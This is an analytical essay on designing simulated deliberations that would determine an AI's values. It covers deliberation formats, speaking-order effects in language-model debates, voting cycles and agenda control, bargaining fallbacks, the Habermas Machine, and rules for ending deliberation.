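Simulated deliberators who need nothing from the outside world could still compete for followers, for the founder's approval and for influence over the verdict. They would have a motive to win arguments without the practical failures that expose bad ideas. For example, a mistaken theory of farming eventually leaves people hungry, but deliberators who don't need to eat would not discover the mistake that way.

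The designer could bring some competition back by dividing the deliberators into many communities and letting the successful ones grow. Christiano mentions a mild form of this, in which states compete to be great places to live. But somebody has to define success, and the definition will favour some values over others. For example, if communities grow by attracting members, one that teaches comfortable people they owe strangers nothing may outgrow one that asks for sacrifices.

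Christiano's other suggestion leaves more to the deliberators. A careful person could look for choices that would make her lose out in a competitive world, then ask whether she endorses them anyway. He fears that most people aren't careful enough to do this without outside pressure.

### Rules from above and rules the group writes

To keep discussion orderly, a designer can give deliberators rules or have them write their own. Uppsala Speaks tried both. Organizers briefed one group on how to deliberate. Another group worked out its own rules and also received mindfulness training, meant to make participants more aware of how they were reasoning. A control group only filled in the questionnaires.

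Niemeyer and colleagues measured the results with a deliberative reason index. Participants rank statements about the issue, such as claims about who is responsible, and then rank the possible policies. For each pair of participants, the researchers compare how much the two agree on the statements with how much they agree on the policies. The index is high when the two levels of agreement match. People who disagree about the policies can still score well if they disagree about the statements to a similar degree.

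| Group | People measured | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefed on the rules | 22 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Wrote its own rules, with mindfulness training | 26 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| No deliberation | 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

Both forums improved a lot, and the group that wrote its own rules gained slightly more (0.24 against 0.19). This is thin evidence for self-written rules, because there was only one group of each kind, their members were different people, and the mindfulness training may explain the difference. A wider analysis of 16 forums gives more support. Each step up a five-level scale of group-building, from a bare minimum to self-written rules with training, was associated with an index about 0.08 higher. Organizers had not assigned those levels at random, so other differences between the forums may have contributed.

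The index also doesn't measure which policy people chose. A designer can use it to learn whether one set of institutions makes people's preferences fit their reasons better, but not whether those institutions also push people towards one policy or another.

When a question was complex, forums with a more direct influence on policy tended to score lower. Niemeyer and colleagues think participants may start behaving strategically when their preferred option is at stake. This is a concern for a simulated deliberation about what an AI should value, because the question is highly complex and the verdict would take effect directly.

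The second concerns dissent. In a forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics behaved strategically while decision-makers were present, and walked out once they realized their views would not prevail. The group's reasoning improved after they left. A designer who judged her institutions by this index could raise the score by making dissenters want to leave. In a simulation, she would also have to decide where those who left could go, and whether the verdict should still reflect their views.

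### Speaking order

Human forums can't show what the same people would have concluded under different rules, because participants remember the first discussion. Language models can repeat a discussion with no memory of the earlier one. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) compares two formats using the same models, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in both.

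The models discussed the 1,000 posts that had most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models had up to four rounds to agree on one of five verdicts, such as that the writer was to blame, that nobody was, or that the models needed more information. In the simultaneous format, every model answered before seeing the others' answers from that round. In the turn-by-turn format, each model saw the answers of those before it.

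In the simultaneous format, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict. It did so in 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of its debates with Gemini, while Claude changed its verdict in 28% of its debates with GPT-4.1 and Gemini in 41%. In the turn-by-turn format, GPT-4.1 became the most compliant of the three models. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 spoke first. When neither could see the other's answer, they agreed 66% of the time.

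Sachdeva and van Nuenen separated two tendencies behind this behaviour. The table shows how much each multiplied the odds that a model would choose a given verdict.

| Model | It gave this verdict in the previous round | Another model has just given it in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 |

If GPT-4.1 would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing a verdict, hearing one other model give that verdict raises the chance to about 90%. Once GPT-4.1 has given its own answer, it sticks to it almost as strongly. Requiring participants to write down a view before hearing the others therefore protects independent judgment, but it can also make them stubborn. A designer could defend a format with or without this rule as fair.

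The format also affects which model's moral judgments prevail. In the simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1's first answer cleared the writer of blame about 80% of the time, compared with a little over half for Claude and Gemini. Because GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict, the others usually reached agreement by accepting its more lenient view. After changing their verdicts, they often also adopted its appeals to personal autonomy and boundaries. In debates among all three models, GPT-4.1 steered more than 70% of cases towards clearing the writer when it spoke first and Claude last, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

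Instructions changed how willing the models were to disagree. When told to value consensus as much as correctness, they changed their verdicts more often but didn't agree more often. When told to concentrate on convincing their opponent, they changed their verdicts less often and agreed much less often. GPT-4.1 was the least flexible throughout.

The researchers ran each experiment only once, so a particular dilemma might come out differently on another try. The three models are also old, and none was a reasoning model. But the main finding doesn't depend on their details. The same participants, with the same cases and stated goal, can reach different moral judgments because of who speaks when.

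### How far language models can stand in for people

Emulated people should behave like the people they are based on, but language models often don't. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu et al., 2025) recorded 2,788 Americans discussing controversial topics in 697 groups of four. Each person talked to the other three one at a time, and gave a private opinion before and after. The researchers then gave language models each participant's background and initial opinion and had them simulate the same discussions. The models' opinions converged much more than the people's did. Training three small models on the human conversations brought convergence closer to the human level, although the models still changed their opinions in somewhat different ways than people did.

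So a designer who tested her institutions on untrained models would probably overestimate how much emulated people conform, and might add protections for dissent that they didn't need. She might also mistake easy agreement for a sign that the institutions worked.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulated-society studies, found that 91.1% broke at least one of six rules for drawing conclusions about people. The rules require, for instance, that the simulated people differ from one another, remember what has happened and don't know what the experiment is testing. Six recent models identified a study's purpose from its instructions 65.2% of the time. When the auditors repeated five well-known kinds of experiment under stricter conditions, the original effects often vanished or reversed.

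These criticisms apply unevenly to the experiments above. In the audit, groups of near-identical participants count as a flaw because human societies don't consist of copies. A simulated deliberation might consist of copies, so the experiments with copies of one model at least have the right structure, though they copy the wrong kind of mind. The participants' lack of memory in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment is a more serious problem, because deliberators would normally remember why they had changed their minds.

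How much this matters also depends on who the deliberators are. If they are emulated people, the model experiments help identify which design choices to test, but human groups are a better guide to the likely results. Leake's kit also allows "elves", which are software stand-ins for people. If a designer builds elves from language models, the deliberation itself could show excessive agreement and sensitivity to speaking order.

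## How disagreements are settled

Deliberators who have read the same library and heard the same arguments may still disagree. The AI needs one verdict, so the designer has to choose a rule for settling disputes before she knows what they will be about. Majority voting is the obvious rule because it treats everyone alike and doesn't depend on any theory of ethics, but it can let whoever arranges the votes determine the verdict.

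### Three factions and a voting cycle

Suppose the deliberators disagree about population ethics, which asks how to compare futures that contain different people. On the total view, the best future has the largest sum of well-being, so adding a happy person makes a future better. On the average view, the best future has the highest well-being per person. On the person-affecting view, a future is better only if it is better for somebody who would exist anyway, so creating a happy person does not in itself make a future better.

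Three factions of equal size rank the views like this:

| Faction | First choice | Second | Third | Complaint about its third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total | Average | Person-affecting | It sees no value in adding happy lives |
| 2 | Average | Person-affecting | Total | It can favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living |
| 3 | Person-affecting | Total | Average | It can count a happy child as a loss because other people are happier |

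Factions 1 and 3 prefer total to average. Factions 1 and 2 prefer average to person-affecting, and factions 2 and 3 prefer person-affecting to total. Each view therefore beats one rival and loses to the other, always by two factions to one.

Now the designer has the deliberators vote on two of the views, then put the winner against the third. If total meets average first, total wins and then loses to person-affecting. If total meets person-affecting first, person-affecting wins and then loses to average. If average meets person-affecting first, average wins and then loses to total. The view introduced last wins every time, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result. Even alphabetical order favors one view, because it puts total last and so gives the AI the total view. Reverse alphabetical order gives it the average view.

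With these rankings, the cycle appears whenever every faction has less than half the votes, even if the factions are unequal in size.

The order of the votes would still matter if the deliberators voted strategically. Suppose they know that the person-affecting view comes last. Faction 1 can see that the total view would lose the final vote, so it votes for the average view in the first round, and the average view then beats the person-affecting view. If everyone reasons this way, each of the three orders still produces a different verdict, and a designer who wants the average view to win puts the person-affecting view last. To pick the right order, she only has to know whether the deliberators will vote strategically.

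A better precaution is to compare all the views at once. Suppose the total, average and person-affecting factions have 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes, and each faction ranks all three views. Suppose also that total beats average by 65 to 35, average beats person-affecting by 75 to 25, and person-affecting beats total by 60 to 40. The Schulze method, a way of counting ranked votes, in effect ignores the weakest victory in a three-way cycle like this one. Here that is person-affecting's victory over total, so total wins whatever the order. But if the designer instead gives each view two points for a first place and one for a second, average wins with 110 points, against 105 for total and 85 for person-affecting. Both methods are respectable, so a designer who can foresee the votes can still choose between two outcomes by choosing the method.

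If the factions are exactly equal, even these methods return a tie. The three views then have symmetrical positions, so no rule that treats all factions and all views alike can choose between them without a lottery.

Some disagreements can't produce cycles. The LessWrong forum post *agenda manipulation* gives the standard exception, in which the options lie along a single line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. The median voter's favourite then beats every other option. A dispute about how much to spend on the distant future might fit this pattern. The three views of population don't fit it, because each is some faction's last choice, and no voter would rank the middle of three points on a line last.

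### How far a series of votes can lead

When policies vary along more than one dimension, the person who sets the agenda may be able to reach almost any outcome. Richard McKelvey proved this in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). In his model, a policy is a point in a space with two or more dimensions, and each voter prefers whichever policy is closer to their ideal point. If every policy loses a majority vote to some other policy, then a sequence of proposals can lead from any policy to any other, with each proposal winning a majority against the one before. The final policy can be one that every voter likes less than the starting point.

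For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe have to decide how much weight the AI should give to animals and to future people, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Ana wants 10 for animals and 30 for future people, written (10, 30). Ben wants (50, 30) and Chloe wants (30, 60). They start with a compromise at (30, 40), and the designer then puts three proposals to them. The table shows how far each policy is from each person's ideal.

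| Policy | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: (30, 40) | 22.4 | 22.4 | 20.0 | |
| First proposal: (12, 52) | 22.1 | 43.9 | 19.7 | Ana and Chloe |
| Second proposal: (12, 9) | 21.1 | 43.4 | 54.1 | Ana and Ben |
| Third proposal: (83, 57) | 77.8 | 42.6 | 53.1 | Ben and Chloe |

Every proposal passes two to one, but by the end all three people are much further from what they want than they were at the start. They would vote unanimously to return to the starting point, so the designer has to stop the voting there to keep this result.

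The designer in this example needs many conditions to hold. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989) list them in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, and McKelvey had recognized most of them himself. The agenda setter must know everyone's preferences. Voters must vote sincerely and be willing to switch for tiny gains, such as the 0.3 points that Ana and Chloe get from the first proposal. The agenda setter must also be free to choose the order of the votes, the number of proposals and how much they differ.

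Relaxing these conditions limits the agenda setter's power. If she has to announce the whole agenda in advance and the voters respond strategically, she can't reach a policy that the starting point "covers", meaning the starting point beats that policy and everything that policy beats. If the starting point has to enter the final vote, as parliamentary procedure in Britain and America normally requires, she can only reach policies that a majority prefers to the starting point. This second rule would have prevented the ending in the table.

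Feld and colleagues also show that moving away from the centre of opinion is harder than moving towards it. The difficulty depends on how close the voters come to having a central policy that no other policy can beat. When they come very close, reaching an extreme outcome usually takes an impractically long agenda or one that jumps wildly back and forth. Feld and colleagues conclude that plausible agendas will probably end near the middle.

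A simulation weakens some of these protections. A designer who can run emulated people through trial votes may know their preferences better than any committee chair could, and people who have a thousand years could get through an agenda of ten thousand votes. But they would also have time to study McKelvey's work and question why the designer keeps calling votes.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extends McKelvey's result from preferences measured by distance to preferences that vary continuously, as long as no two voters' preferences coincide in any small region. The important assumption is that every policy can be beaten by another. With many voters and several dimensions, an unbeaten policy would require an unusually exact balance of opinion, which a slight change in preferences could upset.

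### Agendas in a flying club and a laboratory

Charles Plott and Michael Levine had a practical reason to study agendas. They belonged to a large flying club that would choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) recounts that earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, over which members disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

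Each vote in an agenda of this kind divides the remaining options into two sets and eliminates one. For the three views of population, the first vote might be between keeping the person-affecting view and keeping the other two. A member of faction 2 could vote for the pair because it contains her favourite, or against it because it contains the view she likes least. Plott and Levine's theory predicts the outcome of a given agenda by assuming that each voter follows one of several such rules with some probability.

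Plott and Levine tested the idea in the laboratory with preferences modelled on those of the club's members. Letters stood for the options, and each participant's payment depended on which letter the group chose. The experiments convinced them that the club's decision was not due to chance and that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda can be enough to control the result. They could not say how wide that range was, and thought their principles for predicting an agenda's influence needed improvement.

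These first experiments are a poor model of deliberation because they severely restricted conversation between participants. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), a follow-up, used a design meant to encourage discussion, and the agenda was still a predominant factor in the outcome. Laboratory conversations are much shorter than any deliberation proposed for an AI, but these results count against the hope that discussion alone will remove the agenda's influence.

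Agenda control made little difference in another experiment. Casella (2008), in *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control*, studied committees that voted on a known set of yes-or-no proposals in an order the chair controlled. Each member had one bonus vote to add to any proposal. Most members spent it on the proposal they cared about most, and they earned practically the same as they would have if the chair had not controlled the order. However, passing one proposal did not eliminate another. A designer might therefore do better to split a dispute into independent questions where possible, and keep knockout votes for options that exclude each other.

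### Voting on reasons or on conclusions

Dividing a dispute into questions creates another choice. Suppose the deliberators agree that the AI should create billions of new people if and only if adding happy people makes the world better and the AI could do it without harming anyone already alive.

| | Adding happy people is good | No harm to the living | Create them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
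| Faction 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Faction 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The AI creates the new people if the deliberators vote on the two premises and let the conclusion follow, but not if they vote directly on the conclusion. The results differ because the majority's answers on the premises and the conclusion contradict one another, even though each faction's own answers are consistent.

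The conflict can be more extreme. If there are three premises and each of three equal factions rejects a different one, every premise passes by two to one, and together the premises commit the group to a conclusion that nobody accepts.

Pettit argues in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deliberative democracy leaves open which procedure to use. Its supporters want people to debate their reasons and then decide, but this could mean either that each person draws her own conclusion or that the group draws one from the premises it has accepted.

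There is a good case for voting on premises when the verdict goes to an AI. The AI will face situations the deliberators never considered, and it can apply principles to them more easily than a list of conclusions that don't fit together. The case for voting on conclusions is that people may be surer of what should happen than of why. Someone may be certain that the AI shouldn't create billions of people but give the wrong reason for it.

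The two procedures also lead to different mistakes. Suppose each faction has a 60% chance of judging each premise correctly, independently of the others. If both premises are true, the plan passes 42% of the time when factions vote on the premises and 30% of the time when they vote on the conclusion. If both are false, the figures are 12% and 7%. The plan passes less often in both cases when factions vote on the conclusion, because a faction votes yes only if it accepts every premise. Whether this caution is good depends on whether failing to create a population of happy people is a loss, which is what the factions disagree about.

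The designer may also have to decide what the premises are. Someone could split "no harm to the living" into harm to their safety and harm to their freedom, and the majority might accept one and reject the other. The designer could let the deliberators write the list of premises, but they would need a rule for settling disagreements about it.

### Supermajorities and the status quo

A designer who distrusts narrow majorities may require two-thirds support, or a consensus, before anything changes. This would stop 51% of the deliberators from imposing their values on everyone else. But the rule needs a default that stands if no proposal gets enough support.

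Suppose 60% of the deliberators faced with the earlier choice prefer counting everyone equally (verdict B) to putting the living first (verdict A). A two-thirds rule keeps the default unless at least two-thirds support the alternative, so either verdict would survive if it were the default. Under a consensus rule, a single holdout can preserve the default.

Supermajority rules prevent voting cycles. In the contest between three equal factions, the winning view always gets two-thirds of the vote. If a change requires three-quarters of the vote, no view can replace any other, and the order of the votes no longer matters. But the deliberators then keep whichever view the designer made the default.

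The usual defence of a supermajority rule is that the status quo deserves protection because a bad change may be impossible to undo. This defence is strongest when the default is something like "the AI does nothing drastic and people can decide again later", and weaker when a question has no obvious status quo. If the default is that the AI creates no new people, supporters of the total view need a supermajority, while supporters of the person-affecting view get most of what they want without winning a vote. A designer may regard this default as inaction, but a supporter of the total view could reply that leaving galaxies empty is a choice that gives up enormous value.

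The AI may also be unable to wait for a decision. If it is already running hospitals and power stations, it has to act on some values while the deliberators argue. Its starting values then become the status quo, and the faction that likes them has a reason to keep arguing. This would matter more if a threshold also determined when deliberation ends.

### Bargaining and the cost of failing to agree

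Factions can also bargain, which lets each give way on matters it cares less about. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies this idea to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. It treats the theories as parties to a negotiation and uses the Nash bargaining solution. This is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains, with each gain measured against what that party would get if the talks failed.

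Suppose two factions have 100 units of resources to divide, and each unit is worth as much to a faction as the last. If both get nothing when the talks fail, the fallback is (0, 0). Faction 1's share, x, is the one that maximizes x × (100 − x), so each faction gets 50. Now suppose the designer decides that faction 1 will get 20 units if they fail to agree and faction 2 will get nothing. The product is then (x − 20) × (100 − x), which is largest at x = 60, and the split becomes 60 to 40. In general:

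faction 1's share = its fallback + half of whatever is left after both fallbacks

So each unit the designer adds to one side's fallback shifts half a unit from the other side to that side in the final agreement, even though the talks succeed and nobody uses the fallback. A reviewer who looked only at the agreement would see a voluntary compromise between equals.

A threat has the same effect. If faction 1 can ensure that faction 2 loses 20 units when they fail to agree, the fallback is (0, −20), and the split is again 60 to 40. A designer who lets the factions set their own fallbacks therefore rewards the faction more willing to do damage.

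The designer has to decide whether a faction's size should affect its fallback. If the fallback is a coin toss for everything, each side gets 50 units on average, which leads back to an equal split. Some may find this fair, but supporters of a faction with 90% of the members may ask why the coin isn't weighted.

The outcome also depends on whether the factions negotiate subjects separately or together. Suppose they have 100 units to spend on animals and 100 on settling space. Faction 1 values each unit spent its way at 1 for animals and 0.2 for space, and faction 2 has the opposite priorities. If they bargain over each subject separately, they split both budgets equally, and each faction gets a value of 60. If they bargain over both together, faction 1 decides about animals, faction 2 decides about space, and each gets 100. This is a strong argument for one large negotiation, but it works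 only if both factions can foresee all the important subjects.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining performs well in many of the ways they had hoped. So does its main competitor, which scores each option by its average value across moral theories, weighted by how likely each theory is to be true. They leave open which is better, but the designer of a simulated deliberation has to pick one before the simulation starts.

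### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind have built a system that combines several of these choices and tested it on thousands of people. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, known for his work on how people reach agreement through reasoned discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

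1. About five people privately write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and selects the top statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the winner goes back to them for written criticism.
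6. The system drafts and selects revised statements in the same way. The participants rank those too, and finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

For step 4, the designers used a ranked voting rule that doesn't let near-identical drafts split the vote. This matters because a language model may write one idea in ten slightly different ways. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the Schulze method as an example of such a rule.

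In a test with 75 groups, participants preferred the system's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals. Views within groups also moved closer together. In the first of three main sets of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Average agreement did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions.

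People on the minority side made up 29% of their groups on average. The system gave their opinions a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in line with their share, and 0.36 after the round of criticism. Even so, the participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues found no sign that the number of statements leaning towards the majority explained this shift.

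The underlying language model, Chinchilla, dates from 2022, and any current model would write better drafts, but the designer would still face the same choices. An earlier version of the system could select either the statement with the highest total approval or the one with the highest minimum approval. If three people score one draft 9, 9 and 1 and another 6, 6 and 6, the first rule picks the first draft and the second rule picks the second. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) develops the second approach, judging each statement by how well it fits the person it fits worst.

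### What the machine assumes about agreement

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, the political theorist Nicolás Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the whole design rests on a narrow idea of democracy. According to him, Habermas thought people should enter a discussion open to agreement, but didn't think they had to reach it. The machine, by contrast, counts as a failure if the group doesn't agree, and the group can't end by concluding that its members' positions are irreconcilable.

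The participants also never argue with one another. They write opinions and rank statements alone, and the software does everything in between. Palomo Hernández objects that this treats people's preferences as raw material to combine, when deliberation should give them a chance to work out what their preferences ought to be. The participants didn't choose the topics either. A language model generated the questions from examples the designers had written, and the designers removed any they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection from Volpe, a critic who thinks optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion.

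Some of this criticism is weaker than the rest. Palomo Hernández calls the system's idea of fairness utilitarian, but the evidence comes mainly from the earlier version, which added up approval scores. The 2024 version counts rankings instead. He acknowledges that groups could choose their own topics when using the machine, and that he studied published descriptions of it rather than the machine in use. The objection about agreement is stronger, because the designers trained the system to maximize endorsement.

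The designers' best reply is that common ground can include disagreement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues say a statement could read "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and people could endorse it as a fair account of where they stand. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) likewise notes that an operator could instruct the machine to highlight disagreements. Tessler, Evans and colleagues add that the vote-counting method is a "transparent lever", which anyone can inspect and change, for example to give minorities more weight. Keeping participants apart also has the advantage that nobody has to impress the others. The statements are only proposals, which people can reject.

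This is a good reply for a citizens' assembly, whose members can still vote against the statement they helped write. It is less reassuring for a simulated deliberation whose verdict becomes an AI's goal, because the verdict is no longer just a proposal. A statement that records disagreement would be more honest, but the AI would still need to know what to do about Y. If the lever is transparent, people can see that the designer has made a choice, but not which setting is right.

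The other parts of the system are harder to inspect. The voting rule can only choose among the drafts it receives, and the 2024 system did nothing to ensure variety beyond removing exact duplicates. If no draft defends the person-affecting view, that view can't win under any rule. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also warn that the prediction model may be wrong about people who express themselves in unusual ways, and suggest letting participants see and correct its predictions. They have no complete answer to people who misstate their opinions to pull the statement their way, and deliberators with centuries to study the system would have time to learn how to do this.

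Later work tries to include more people. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the bottleneck, since participants still have to read, write and come back. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and then among the ten groups. People could check the statements at every level, which would be hard with a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

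The seating plan could affect the result when 1,000 people deliberate at tables of ten, with ten tables in each of ten groups. If each level followed its majority, a view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six groups. A designer could therefore seat 216 supporters (6 × 6 × 6) so that they defeat the other 784 people. A system that looks for common ground should be less vulnerable than one that counts majorities, though nobody has tested it at this scale. Drawing the seats by lot would make this outcome extremely unlikely, provided the designer draws only once.

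## When deliberation stops and what it may remember

The majority view among the deliberators can change many times, and the AI gets whichever view is ahead when deliberation ends. The designer can end deliberation after a fixed time, when opinion settles, or when the deliberators say they have finished. She can also let it run indefinitely and have the AI act on interim conclusions.

### Setting a deadline

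Real forums mostly end at a deadline. newDemocracy (2020), an Australian foundation that runs citizens' forums, recommends at least five full days of deliberation spread over nine weeks, and perhaps six days over 14 weeks for complex topics. It acknowledges that the length more often depends on the time available. A simulation might fit a thousand years of deliberation into an afternoon, so its designer would have few practical reasons to choose one length over another.

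A deadline favours ideas that people can explain and accept quickly. Suppose most deliberators accept the simple case for counting everyone equally (verdict B) within 50 years, but they need another 300 years to work out the best objections. A 100-year deliberation then returns B, and a 500-year one may return A. A designer could defend either length, as both seem long enough.

People who know the deadline can also exploit it. A faction that is ahead with a year to go has a reason to fill that year with procedural questions.

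A deadline also doesn't adjust to how hard the question turns out to be. *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of gathering costly information before a decision. Some participants had to fix the amount in advance, while others could decide as they went along whether to continue. Those who fixed the amount gathered too much. Those who could decide as they went were better off overall, particularly in groups that needed unanimity to stop. These were short laboratory tasks with right answers, but the results support letting the stopping point depend on how the deliberation is going.

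### Waiting for opinion to settle

Christiano later explained, in a discussion of act-based and goal-directed AI systems, that his approach to indirect normativity lets people reflect for long enough that we expect their views to have converged adequately. He was replying to a researcher who wanted to infer a person's or committee's values directly from behaviour, by finding the utility function that best explains it. Christiano objected that this assumes people already act on settled values. His own approach needs no theory of how their minds work, only predictions of what will happen as they reflect.

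This is an advantage, but somebody still has to decide what "adequately" means. Each deliberator might have stopped changing her mind while the group remains split, or the group might have agreed for only a decade. In a related discussion, Christiano suggested that people may have conflicting preferences about their preferences, and that these could develop differently depending on the path reflection takes. If so, two groups could converge on different values.

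A jar of coloured balls shows how opinion can settle for no good reason. The jar starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. After 998 draws, the jar holds 1,000 balls, and the share of red appears to have converged because one more draw changes it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Before the first draw, though, every possible share from 0.1% to 99.9% was equally likely, and the first few draws had a large effect on the result.

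In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) use a similar model for debates among copies of a language model. Each copy keeps a running tally of the answers it sees and chooses its next answer with probability proportional to the tally. Choi and colleagues prove that a copy's belief in the correct answer is then a martingale, meaning that a round of debate may raise or lower it but doesn't change it on average.

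They also ran debates among five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven sets of questions. When every copy saw all the others' answers, average accuracy was 73.8% after two rounds, 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. A simple majority vote before any debate scored 76.9%. A small Llama model showed the same pattern.

The proof doesn't cover every debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) notes that the proof relies on a symmetry condition, under which each copy's belief matches the average belief of those it listens to. It also notes that other researchers have proved conditions under which debate beats voting. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows one way to break the symmetry. If copies state how confident they are, give more weight to confident answers, and tend to be more confident when they are right, their beliefs move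 towards the truth. A researcher can check whether confidence and correctness go together in arithmetic, but not in population ethics, where nobody has a set of known correct answers.

Stable agreement can also come from fatigue or conformity. After 300 years of argument, the last dissenters may give in because they are tired of holding everyone else up. A rule that ends deliberation once opinion settles would then favor the faction with the most stamina. Conformity can also last, as it did among De Marzo and colleagues' language models after the researchers removed the copies with fixed opinions that had started it.

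People can also settle on a view because others already hold it. Philosophers call the state in which someone's principles and judgments about cases fit together reflective equilibrium. The usual method for reaching it is to adjust each in turn to fit the other until nothing needs changing. *Precedent and rest stop convergence in reflective equilibrium* points out that this description ignores precedent, meaning what people know about the principles and judgments others have adopted. Precedent can be a sensible guide, but people who follow it aren't judging independently.

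The designer can test an apparent consensus before accepting it. She could give the participants a long break and then ask them again, or introduce newcomers who have read the arguments but don't know which side won. If the newcomers split evenly, the original agreement was probably due in part to fatigue or loyalty.

### A random walk between two thresholds

Stopping thresholds can favour one side even when the debate is balanced. Suppose 50% of the deliberators support a change to the AI's values. Each year, support rises or falls by one percentage point with equal probability, for reasons unrelated to the merits of the change. The designer adopts the change if support reaches 67% and rejects it if support falls to 33%. Both thresholds are 17 points from the starting level, so the change is adopted half the time.

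Now suppose she rejects the change as soon as support falls to 40%. She could reasonably say that it wastes everybody's time to keep discussing a proposal that three-fifths of the group oppose. But support now has to fall only 10 points for her to reject the change, while it still has to rise 17 points for her to adopt it.

The change's chance of winning follows from one fact about an unbiased walk. A rise and a fall are equally likely each year, so expected support next year equals support this year. Repeating this step shows that expected support when the debate ends is still 50%. The debate is certain to end eventually, at either 67% or 40%. If p is the chance that it ends at 67%, then:

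67p + 40(1 − p) = 50

27p = 10

p = 10/27, or about 37%

The same equation with 33 in place of 40 gives p = 1/2. In general:

chance of adoption = (starting support − rejection threshold) ÷ (adoption threshold − rejection threshold)

| Adopt at | Reject at | Chance of adoption | Average length of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 33% | 50% | 289 years |
| 67% | 40% | 37% | 170 years |
| 67% | 0% | 75% | 850 years |

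In the last row, the designer never drops a proposal while anyone still supports it. This seemingly open-minded rule makes adoption much more likely, because a proposal can have low support for any number of centuries and still be adopted the first time support reaches 67%.

Good arguments can compensate for a tilted threshold only if they raise support enough. Suppose the change is slightly easier to argue for, so that support rises in 51% of years and falls in 49%. With thresholds of 67% and 33%, the change wins about 66% of the time. Raising the rejection threshold to 40% reduces this to about 50%, which almost exactly cancels the advantage of having better arguments.

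Real opinion doesn't move in equal, independent steps. Supporters may become more committed as they gain allies, or opponents may organize when they see themselves losing. The designer could still check her thresholds by asking what result they would produce if the arguments had no effect.

### Letting the deliberators decide

The deliberators know more than the designer about whether they have finished. Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) lets Cindy, the simulated deliberator, decide when to stop. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, the chain of Cindys continues until one begins her answer with a phrase such as "okay, i'm done for sure:". The text after that phrase becomes the final answer.

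Letting any Cindy end the deliberation gives the most power to whichever one is most willing to stop. Suppose the problem takes 10,000 intervals to solve, and each Cindy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly believing that she has solved it. The chain then has a 37% chance of reaching the end without one of them stopping it early by mistake. The designer could require several later Cindys to confirm the answer, which would catch occasional overconfidence but not a mistake that Cindy reliably makes.

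Groups have a further problem because their members may want to stop for different reasons. *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012) analyses committees that vote on whether to continue. Members who want to stop while their favourite option is ahead can easily recruit impatient members, which gives the other side a reason to compete for those votes before it loses them. Under majority rule, one very impatient member can cause the whole group to rush.

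Requiring a supermajority to stop prevents this. Chan and Suen find that one extremely patient member can't keep everyone there forever under such a rule. *Deliberating collective decisions* (2018) develops the analysis and finds that more diverse preferences, more patient members and rules closer to unanimity all lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. In laboratory experiments, Reshidi and colleagues likewise found that groups using majority rule made especially hasty and inaccurate decisions.

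In the 2018 model, members of a balanced committee would all rather let a moderate chair decide when to stop than require unanimity. A designer might want to use this rule, but she would have to identify a moderate before the debate begins, and someone halfway between two factions on animals may be at one extreme on future people.

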